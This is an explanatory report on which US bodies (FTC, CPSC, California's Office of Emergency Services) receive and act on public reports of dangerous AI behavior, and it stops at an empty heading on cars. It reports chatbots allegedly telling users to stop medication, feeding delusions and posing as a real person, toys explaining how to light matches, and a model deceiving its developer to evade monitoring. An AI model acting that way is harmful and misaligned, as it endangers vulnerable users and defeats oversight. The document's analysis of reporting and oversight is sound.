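# Which Government Bodies Can Receive and Act on Public Reports of Dangerous AI Behavior

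## What does it take for a government body to act on a report about AI?

Government bodies that accept public reports of dangerous behavior by artificial intelligence (AI) systems include consumer-protection agencies, product-safety regulators, state attorneys general and a few new offices for the most capable models. Most of these bodies were set up long before chatbots existed, and they take complaints about AI through the same forms and phone lines as other complaints. No single US agency collects all of these reports.

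AI-specific rules are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only four jurisdictions had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since done so too. These laws place duties mainly on the companies that build or supply the systems. Older, more general laws largely determine what happens to a report from anyone else.

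### Outsiders, developers and insiders

An outsider report comes from someone who does not work for the AI's developer, such as a user, parent, researcher or affected company. Outsiders usually have no legal or other obligation to report. They normally cannot see the developer's logs and may not know which model was running.

In contrast, a developer that is required to report an incident holds the evidence and breaks the law by staying silent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", a narrow class of severe events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority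 within 24 hours. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider, and the law on it deals mostly with protecting that person from the employer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who used it. These protections don't cover contractors or the outside firms that test models for developers, so these evaluators are close to being outsiders, though unusually well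 informed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended a legal safe harbor for such evaluators alongside whistleblower protection, and treated the reporting of harm after release as a separate instrument.

Companies do not catch every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people need not have been outsiders, so the figure is weak evidence of how many reports the public could supply. Their stronger point is that harms with diffuse effects may leave no trace a provider could detect, so these harms come to light only if the people affected tell someone.

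### Incidents, hazards and flaws

The usual definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization based in Paris. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as one or more events or circumstances in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction of the system, directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
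- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same kind that has not caused harm but could plausibly lead to an incident.

Some of the OECD's clarifications matter a good deal for outsiders. The OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health and treats a near miss as a hazard. It also includes misuse, whether or not the user intended it, and events involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions and added that anyone should be able to report, provided the reports meet certain quality standards.

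A flaw, a term from security and safety research, is a reproducible weakness or unsafe behavior in an AI system, whether or not it has caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects, and treats them as the broadest category. If a chatbot regularly gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller, that tendency is a flaw. If a user gets the wrong dose but notices in time, the near miss is a hazard. If the user takes the pills and falls ill, it is an incident.

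Definitions of an AI incident differ. Wei and Heim include near misses. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", in which harm has already occurred, while California's list includes one event that can come before any harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A flaw that a researcher finds early, when fixing it would do the most good, may therefore not be reportable under a given law.

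Whoever receives a report must then triage it by judging how urgent and credible it is and sending it to whoever can deal with it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the person reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems they surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text, and a parent reporting a talking toy may not know even the name.

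### Four conditions

A government body can act on an outsider's report if it has a channel for receiving such reports, jurisdiction over the matter and the legal power to act, but it has to act only if it also has a duty to follow up.

1. *An intake channel open to anyone.* This is the form, portal, phone line or address through which the body accepts reports. It must take them from people who are neither regulated companies nor their employees, and people must be able to find it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting options that already existed.
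2. *Jurisdiction over the product and the harm.* A body needs legal authority over both. A privacy regulator may have authority over how a chatbot company handles personal data and none over the medical advice the chatbot gives. Bommasani and colleagues thought that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that reports uncover without new AI-specific powers, and that a review of their authority would show where the gaps are.
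3. *Power to compel information or a remedy.* The body can make a company hand over logs and test results, or can make it change, recall or stop selling a product, or pay. Without such power it can only ask.
4. *A follow-up duty.* The law obliges the body to acknowledge the report, investigate it, decide on it or answer the sender. These obligations differ a lot in strength. A duty to acknowledge can mean no more than an automatic e-mail.

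California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts public reports about AI but has little clear power to act on them. Members of the public and frontier developers can file confidential reports through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the reports must concern what the law calls critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Losing your savings on a chatbot's investment advice would not qualify. Even when an event qualifies, the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. The institute also finds it unclear what consequences will follow from reports by companies and insiders.

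Bodies that receive reports are sometimes deliberately given weak powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary safety-reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator, because people are more candid with a body that cannot fine them. They also note that a regulator may prefer not to solicit reports that could make it look bad. In the industries they studied, systems that tried to both learn from incidents and punish them were rare, and the two aims usually called for opposite designs. A body without powers can be a good place to collect near misses, but it is a poor place to send a warning about a product that may soon hurt someone else, unless it passes the warning on.

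### Why a US agency can decline to act

A federal agency can have a public reporting form, clear jurisdiction and strong powers and still choose not to act on a report. This freedom to decide whether to pursue a possible violation is called enforcement discretion. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which began when outsiders asked a federal agency to act.

Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put warnings on the labels of the drugs used, seize the drugs from state prisons and recommend prosecutions. They argued that the agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes, but nobody had tested them for executions, and untrained staff might use them in ways that caused a slow and painful death. The FDA's commissioner refused, writing that the agency's jurisdiction was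 unclear and that in any event it generally pursued such cases only where there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. The prisoners sued and won in the appeals court. The Supreme Court reversed, and all nine justices agreed on that result.

The argument depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The Act lets a person wronged by an agency seek judicial review, and it counts a failure to act as an action. But it exempts whatever is "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court read this exemption to cover cases in which a statute gives judges no meaningful standard for assessing the agency's choice, and held that courts should presume it applies when an agency declines to enforce.

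Its reasons were mostly practical. An agency deciding whether to pursue a case has to consider whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It "generally cannot act against each technical violation", and judges are badly placed to rank its priorities. An agency that doesn't act also uses no coercive power against anyone's liberty or property, the interests courts most often step in to protect. Finally, declining to act resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive branch.

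Congress can override the presumption by writing the statute differently. The Court's example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a case about a disputed union election. Under the labor statute, once a union member complained, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate such complaint" and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" bring a civil action. Judges could review the Secretary's refusal to sue because the statute gave them a standard to apply. The food and drug statute only authorized the government "to conduct examinations and investigations". The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020) notes that courts are more willing to review inaction when a statute sets clear standards for enforcement or names the conditions that trigger it. Whether a court will review a federal agency's failure to act on a report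 about an AI product therefore depends heavily on whether the statute uses "may" or "shall", and on the duties and conditions it sets out.

The Court did not decide whether judges could review a refusal based only on an agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. The first question could matter for AI, because an agency may well answer that a chatbot is not a product it regulates. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption against review was wrong. He would have let courts review refusals and defer to any agency that gave a sensible reason, such as more pressing problems elsewhere. He also pointed out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain itself when it denies certain written petitions. That is a kind of follow-up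 duty, though an ordinary complaint submitted through a web form probably does not trigger it.

Courts still apply the majority's rule. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which an appeals court would not review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the commission's regulations overcame the presumption. Judge Katsas (2025), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the same result when environmental groups challenged the federal energy regulator's refusal to act against a gas pipeline in Puerto Rico. Even a favorable statute may not be enough. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has also severely limited who has standing (the right to bring a case) to challenge government inaction.

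An agency can still act on a report, but the sender usually cannot force it to. The Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies, so state and foreign bodies follow their own rules, some of which are stricter.

### Four sample reports

The reports below are invented, but each is of a kind that a government body could plausibly receive.

- *The chatbot report.* A woman writes that her brother has spent weeks talking to a general-purpose chatbot, which agrees with his belief that strangers are watching him through the walls. He has stopped taking his medication and no longer leaves his apartment. She has copies of the conversations.
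- *The toy report.* A father writes that his five-year-old daughter's talking toy, which uses an AI model to answer questions, told her where people keep matches and how to light one. He took the toy away before she tried it.
- *The shared-flaw report.* A university researcher writes that the same short passage of text makes the models of four companies give dangerous instructions that they normally refuse to give. The researcher can reproduce the behavior at will, has not published it and knows of nobody who has come to harm.
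- *The agent report.* A logistics company writes that an AI agent got into its network with an employee's stolen password and copied customer files. The company does not know which model the agent runs on, who started it or whether anyone still controls it.

In the OECD's terms, the brother's case is an incident because his health has suffered, although his sister may struggle to show how much the chatbot contributed. The toy's answer is a near miss and therefore a hazard. The researcher has found a flaw and has at least four companies to tell. The logistics company has an incident with real losses and better evidence than any of the others, but it cannot name a developer or an operator, so even a regulator with full powers would not yet know whom to give orders to.

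## What does the Federal Trade Commission do with a complaint about an AI product?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, and the woman worried about her brother's chatbot would probably start there. The FTC takes reports from anyone, has authority over most businesses and can compel companies to hand over documents, but it has very few obligations to the people who file reports.

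### From the form to the database

She can fill in the agency's ReportFraud form online, call a toll-free number or send a letter. The form suits scams better than chatbots. According to the National Elder Fraud Hotline's *Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026), she first picks a category, such as "An Impersonator" or "Sweepstakes, Prize, Lottery", with "Something Else" for whatever doesn't fit. She can stay anonymous, but she can't attach documents, so she would have to describe her brother's conversations in a comments box. At the end she gets a report number and, if she gave an e-mail address, a confirmation with suggested next steps, but nobody at the FTC will phone her to discuss the report.

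If she calls instead, an employee of the contractor Leidos enters her complaint. Another contractor scans letters, which Leidos staff then enter too. The FTC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Sentinel Network Services (SNS)* (2025) describes these steps and states that people may report on someone else's behalf, which matters when the person harmed is too ill to do it.

All of these routes lead to Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC's lawyers, investigators, data analysts and economists can search. Outside law-enforcement agencies can also search it if they sign a confidentiality agreement, and in 2024 it had more than 2,600 such users worldwide. Users can look up a company by name, narrow the results by keyword, and set an alert for new complaints that match. An investigator looking into chatbots and medication could find the sister's report within minutes, but only by thinking to search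 for it. AI isn't on the FTC's list of topics that Sentinel covers, which includes identity theft and debt collection. The agency does not check complaints for accuracy before investigators see them, and it deletes them after five years.

The FTC uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn the public about trends, but it doesn't respond to each one, spokesperson Juliana Henderson told FedScoop for *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* says the agency does not intervene in individual disputes. The FTC also takes cross-border complaints through econsumer, an international site whose page *How We Use and Share Your Data* warns that government agencies may never open a complaint. However, the FTC may show a complaint to the company concerned so that the company can address it, after getting a promise of confidentiality.

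### What the FTC could do about dangerous advice

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Most of its AI cases have involved deception. It pursued DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service. A company that markets a chatbot as a safe source of medical advice could face a similar case, but the brother was using a general-purpose chatbot, and his sister may not be able to point to any false claim the company made about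 it.

That leaves unfairness. Under the test that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Suppose a chatbot advises a man with a psychotic illness to stop taking his prescribed medication. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness counts risks to health and safety as substantial injury, though it ordinarily excludes emotional distress on its own. A relapse would qualify. The statute also covers practices that are *likely* to injure, so the FTC could in principle act on a hazard or a flaw before anyone relapsed. It would be harder to show that the advice resulted from a company practice. One bad answer among billions may be a fluke, but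 a company that keeps selling a model after tests showed that it regularly gives this advice has chosen to do so. The FTC would need the company's test results and logs to tell the difference, and it has the power to demand them.

The company would argue that users could reasonably avoid the harm, because it gives disclaimers and anyone can call a doctor. That argument is decent for most users but much weaker for a man whose illness affects his judgment. The 1980 statement lists undue influence over highly susceptible people as an example of harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. The sister's account of his condition would be useful evidence that he was susceptible in this way.

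The company would also argue, surely correctly, that people benefit from a chatbot that can discuss drugs and their side effects. But the FTC could compare the chatbot with a version that has a safeguard against telling people to stop their treatment. If the safeguard costs little and rarely blocks a useful answer, those benefits do little to justify leaving it out. If it makes the chatbot refuse every question about medication, the company has a real defense.

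So the FTC would have an arguable but new case, and the company might well raise the First Amendment. Keith Fentonmiller argues in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) that developers' choices about what a model will output deserve the protection that the Supreme Court has given to video games and to platforms' editorial decisions. Fentonmiller was criticizing a proposed FTC policy on deception rather than a case about injury, and a court might view advice that puts someone in the hospital quite differently.

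The FTC may win a case without recovering any money. It can order a company to change its practices or ask a court to do so. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it cannot get refunds for consumers through its main power to seek injunctions, and a company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually pays no civil penalty.

The statute doesn't require the FTC to start a proceeding either. It says the commission "shall" issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, which resembles the labor statute in *Dunlop*. But the commission must also believe that a proceeding would be in the public interest.

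### What people have reported

Three news organizations have used public records requests to obtain complaints about AI. WIRED got 200 that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on a request for one year of ChatGPT complaints, which returned 93. FedScoop's request covered several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and returned about 200. Adding these figures would count some complaints more than once. A Utah mother, for instance, seems to appear in both WIRED's set and Gizmodo's.

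A mother called the FTC from Salt Lake City in March 2025. According to the record Gizmodo printed, her son was having a delusional breakdown, and ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She wanted help to make it stop. She had not complained to OpenAI because she couldn't find a contact number. There is no public record of what the FTC did with her call.

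Hers was one of at least seven complaints in WIRED's set alleging severe psychological harm. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes these as cases in which a chatbot allegedly caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. Gizmodo's set includes the case of a Virginia user in their early sixties who went more than 24 hours without sleep, believing assassins were after them. In other complaints, one person reported burned skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine, and another reported that a puppy got sick after they followed ChatGPT's feeding advice.

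Many of the other complaints have nothing to do with dangerous behavior and concern billing, usage limits or subscriptions that people could not cancel. In the file that FedScoop (2025) released, one person describes losing $8,571 to a fake job scheme whose website merely had "openai" in its address. Researchers' warnings are mixed in with these complaints. In February 2025, someone who identified as an independent researcher in AI ethics and safety told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted it was dangerous and programmed to deceive users.

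That complaint also shows why these reports are hard to judge. A chatbot can produce a false confession, so the transcript is good evidence of what the user read but not of how the company designed the product. The FTC had removed the names from the complaints, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify them.

The counts also can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. Gizmodo put ChatGPT's audience at about 700 million people a week, and seven severe complaints in 32 months would be surprisingly few if everyone who was harmed reported it. More likely, hardly anyone thinks to tell the FTC about a conversation with a chatbot.

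### Did the complaints lead to anything?

In September 2025, six months after the mother's call, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without alleging that anyone broke the law. These studies tend to end in a report. The FTC issued orders for an earlier study, on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, in January 2024 and published the staff's findings a year later (FTC, 2025). It does not appear to have published findings from the chatbot study.

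The leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) wrote to the FTC in February asking it to widen the study and to brief them by the end of the month. In its orders, the FTC had asked for data on several groups of young users but put everyone aged 25 or older into one category, so the data would reveal little about the elderly. The senators described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had trouble focusing after a stroke. He was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real person and given him an address.

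Later in 2026, the FTC opened an investigation that, unlike the 2025 study, can lead directly to a case. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency was looking into whether the companies had violated the FTC Act. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms and recent safety incidents.

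It is hard to show that complaints from the public caused any of this, because the FTC had plenty of other prompts. In early 2025 the American Psychological Association asked it to investigate chatbots that claimed to be therapists, relying on lawsuits by teenagers' families, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*. In August 2025, a month before the study began, Reuters published its account of Wongbandue's death, and the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The senators cited Reuters and mentioned no consumer complaints. Going by Curi's report, the 2026 subpoenas were at least partly about recent incidents already in the news.

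The FTC has also acted on AI without an obvious complaint to prompt it. In July 2026, it proposed a policy that warns companies they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers.

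Complaints may still have helped in ways outsiders can't see, because FTC investigations are mostly confidential. According to Military Consumer, a government site for service members, FTC staff read reports to spot patterns and build cases. When FedScoop asked whether the FTC was using the AI complaints to investigate any particular service, Henderson did not say. The sister's report might therefore support a case about many users without her ever learning of it.

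### Intimate images have their own route

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives people a much firmer right, but only over intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host user material must offer a way to request removal. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states that it was published without consent and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

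If the platform fails to do so, the victim can complain to the FTC, which enforces this part of the law and can seek civil penalties even for a first violation. The platform's 48-hour limit doesn't apply to the FTC, which sets its own priorities, as it does in other areas. The duty to remove an image falls on whoever hosts it, so a company whose AI model generates a fake and shows it only to the person who asked for it may have nothing to remove.

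### Advocacy filings and rulemaking petitions

A person who wants more than an entry in Sentinel can take the evidence to an advocacy group. Any organization can formally ask the FTC to investigate, setting out the facts and the legal argument at any length. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) did this in March 2023, asking the agency to investigate OpenAI and, as Fortune (2023) reported, to stop further commercial releases of GPT models until safeguards were in place. In July the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, according to FedScoop's *FTC investigating OpenAI for possible ‘reputational harm’ caused by ChatGPT*.

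CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* presents the investigation as a result of CAIDP's complaint. The timing is consistent with this, but the FTC also had other reasons to investigate. Its letter cited a bug, which OpenAI itself had disclosed, that let some users see other people's chat histories. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, told a House committee hearing that month that the agency had heard reports of leaked personal information and defamatory falsehoods (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). OpenAI continued to release GPT models. A formal filing is easier to notice than a web form submission and gives the staff a legal theory to work from, but the FTC has no more duty to act on it.

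The FTC does have to answer a petition for a new rule. The Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person ask an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and an agency that refuses must explain why, a duty Justice Marshall pointed to in *Heckler*. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that courts can review such a refusal, although they give the agency a lot of latitude. A petition might ask for a rule requiring companies to test whether their companion chatbots advise users to stop taking medication. If the FTC adopted the rule, a company could face civil penalties for a first violation. But the procedure Congress set for FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices usually takes years, so a petition won't quickly help a family dealing with a chatbot that gives harmful advice.

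## Who takes reports about AI in toys, cars and medical devices in the United States?

A physical product that contains AI usually has a federal safety regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers toys and most household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical devices. All three take reports from the public, publish many of them without the sender's name, and can order a recall. Their duties after receiving a report differ a lot. The CPSC must send a report to the manufacturer and publish it within about three weeks. NHTSA must decide on a formal petition within 120 days. The FDA has hardly any duty to respond to an ordinary report.

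### Filing a report on SaferProducts.gov

A father whose daughter's toy explained how to light a match can report it on SaferProducts.gov, a public database that Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to create in 2008. Under 15 U.S.C. § 2055a, the database takes reports of harm from consumers, health care professionals, child service providers, public safety bodies and government agencies. They can submit reports online, by phone or on paper. The CPSC's regulations define consumers to include relatives, lawyers and people who saw the product in use.

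To be published, a report must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer or brand, and give the sender's contact details. The sender must also confirm that the report is accurate as far as they know and agree to its publication. The father can find most of what he needs on the toy's box. He doesn't have to know which AI model the toy uses, and the law doesn't require the CPSC to tell that model's developer about his report.

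Once he has filed a complete report, the following deadlines apply:

1. Within 5 business days, the CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer "to the extent practicable". The manufacturer can comment, ask the CPSC to publish its comments, and ask it to remove trade secrets.
2. Within 10 business days of sending it, the CPSC publishes the report. If the father left out the model or serial number, the CPSC must ask him for it, or for a photograph, and publishes on the 15th business day whether or not he replies.
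3. If the CPSC receives notice before publication that the report is materially inaccurate, it can hold the report back for up to 5 more days. It must then correct any material inaccuracy, add a correction or leave the false information out.

The CPSC can't publish the father's name, and it can give his name to the manufacturer only if he agrees in writing. The manufacturer may then use it only to verify the report.

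These deadlines are unusually firm for an American agency, because the statute uses the word "shall". But they require the CPSC only to forward and publish reports. That section of the statute doesn't require the CPSC to investigate a report or tell the sender what it concluded.

Publication still has some value because other parents can read about a toy long before any investigation ends. The CPSC must normally warn a company before releasing information that identifies it and take reasonable steps to check the information's accuracy, but Congress exempted the public's reports from those requirements. Manufacturers can sue to block a report. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland stopped the CPSC from publishing a report that linked an infant's death to a company's product, after finding the report materially inaccurate.

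The father's case is less certain because his daughter was not hurt. The statute defines harm as injury, illness or death, or a risk of any of these "as determined by the Commission". His report can therefore go into the database without an injury, but only if the CPSC agrees that a toy's conversation about matches creates a risk of the kind it regulates.

### What happened when testers found unsafe AI toys

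Testers have found toys that behave much like his daughter's. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, has tested AI toys two years in a row. In 2025, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma told the group's researchers where to find knives and matches and engaged in sexually explicit conversation. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) reports that the bear's safeguards worked at first but broke down as the conversation went on.

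The group tested seven toys for its 2026 report. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained step by step how to light a match, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as three, told them where to find bleach, batteries and plastic bags. It also gave sexually explicit answers, as it had the year before, although Alilo had said after the first test that it was conducting a detailed review. Kumma did better and cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

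Researchers held these conversations and were looking for problems, so the tests show what a toy can say to a persistent user, but not how often children hear it. Seven toys is also a small sample, since child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Still, a toy that fails the same test two years in a row has a reproducible flaw, which is better evidence than most parents could supply.

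In January 2026, three senators wrote to the CPSC to ask what it was doing about AI toys. In the letter, which Senator Amy Klobuchar's office published in *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, they asked how many of these toys were in circulation, what independent testing the toys underwent before sale, and whether the CPSC needed more authority from Congress. The CPSC lists a reply about AI toys, dated February 13, in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman's Letters*.

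Three days later, Feldman told a toy industry trade fair that the CPSC protects people from physical injury and "is not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). In his view, it has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". He said the CPSC had enough authority to deal with AI toys that could physically injure children, but had found no evidence that putting AI into toys had led to any real-world injuries.

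Under this policy, the CPSC would clearly handle a talking bear whose battery overheats, but not one that talks about sex. The father's report is harder to classify. A burn is a physical injury, and the toy operates by answering questions, so he could argue that its operation would have caused the burn. The CPSC could answer that the match would have caused it, after a child chose to follow spoken instructions. Feldman's phrase could support either reading, but his remark about content suggests that the father would lose.

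The lack of known injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The CPSC gets much of its injury data from hospital emergency departments, and a nurse treating a burned child has little reason to write down what a toy said earlier. Parents who hear that the CPSC doesn't regulate conversations also have less reason to report what a toy says.

Others acted on the tests sooner. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys flagged in the 2026 report, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. On November 24, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys such as talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, as reported by King (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*. Two senators had instead asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing age-inappropriate AI toys unfairly and deceptively,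 according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026), in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*. The FTC may also be the better place to report toys that spy on children, because it enforces the federal law on children's online privacy. Daily Voice described two toys that listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, one of which also took photographs unexpectedly.

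Hinduja thinks that scrutiny works better than bans. Kumma's maker withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit after the test results became public, and a ban would leave researchers with little to study. Kumma's improvement in 2026 supports this view, but the Alilo bunny got the same publicity and failed again. Companies that don't respond to publicity are a good reason to have a regulator.

### Is software a consumer product?

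The CPSC has jurisdiction over consumer products. Section 3 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* defines a consumer product as any "article, or component part thereof" made or distributed for consumers to buy, use or enjoy at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The definition excludes motor vehicles and medical devices, among other things, because other agencies regulate them.

Software that comes inside a physical product is almost certainly covered. In 2014, Nest Labs and the CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence an alarm by waving could also keep it from sounding in a fire. Nest fixed the alarms with a software update that switched off the feature. The software in a talking toy could likewise be a component part, although some companies might dispute this when the AI runs on a distant server. For example, the Alilo bunny's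 chatbot costs $4.99 a month, so its maker could argue that it sells a toy and a separate service.

It is much less clear that the CPSC could regulate a chatbot app that someone downloads to a phone. The best arguments that it could are these:

- The definition doesn't say that an article has to be tangible, and it covers things that companies give away as well as things they sell.
- The Act defines a risk of injury to include "serious or frequent illness", and doesn't say that the illness must be physical.
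- Judges have begun to treat some apps as products in lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability claims against Character.AI go forward, as far as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.
- The same model can give a child the same instructions through a phone or a teddy bear, so it seems arbitrary to protect the child from only one of them.

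The arguments on the other side are stronger. "Article" ordinarily means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the word did not cover digital data in a trade statute, and a software company would surely cite that case. The Act's remedies, such as repair, replacement and seizure, also suit goods better than online services. The Florida ruling concerned state liability law, which courts can develop case by case, whereas the CPSC has only the authority Congress gave it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the CPSC couldn't count on winning if it claimed broader authority.

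A parent can therefore report a chatbot inside a toy to the CPSC, which may publish the report, but a complaint about a chatbot app is better sent elsewhere. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the definition.

### Who controls the CPSC in late 2026

Congress made the CPSC an independent commission with five members, whom the president could remove only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired three Democratic members in May 2025. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2026 and held that the Constitution allowed the firings. The judge closed the case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). He also cited a June Supreme Court ruling that let the president fire FTC commissioners at will.

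The CPSC had meanwhile lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs for formal votes. According to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), it regained its quorum on September 8, when the second of two new commissioners joined Feldman, who remained acting chairman. In 2025 the White House proposed moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress.

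The CPSC can therefore vote on rules and orders again, but its members no longer have legal protection from removal by the president. Feldman had already described the agency's approach to AI as consistent with the administration's policy of promoting American leadership in the technology. A president who wanted the CPSC to address unsafe conversations could replace its members with people who agreed.

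Even if the commission wanted to act, it would need companies to cooperate. It can demand documents and, after a hearing, order a company to stop selling a product and to offer a repair, replacement or refund. But NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) notes that virtually all toy recalls are voluntary. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* also describes more than a year of cuts at the agency.

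### Complaints and petitions about cars

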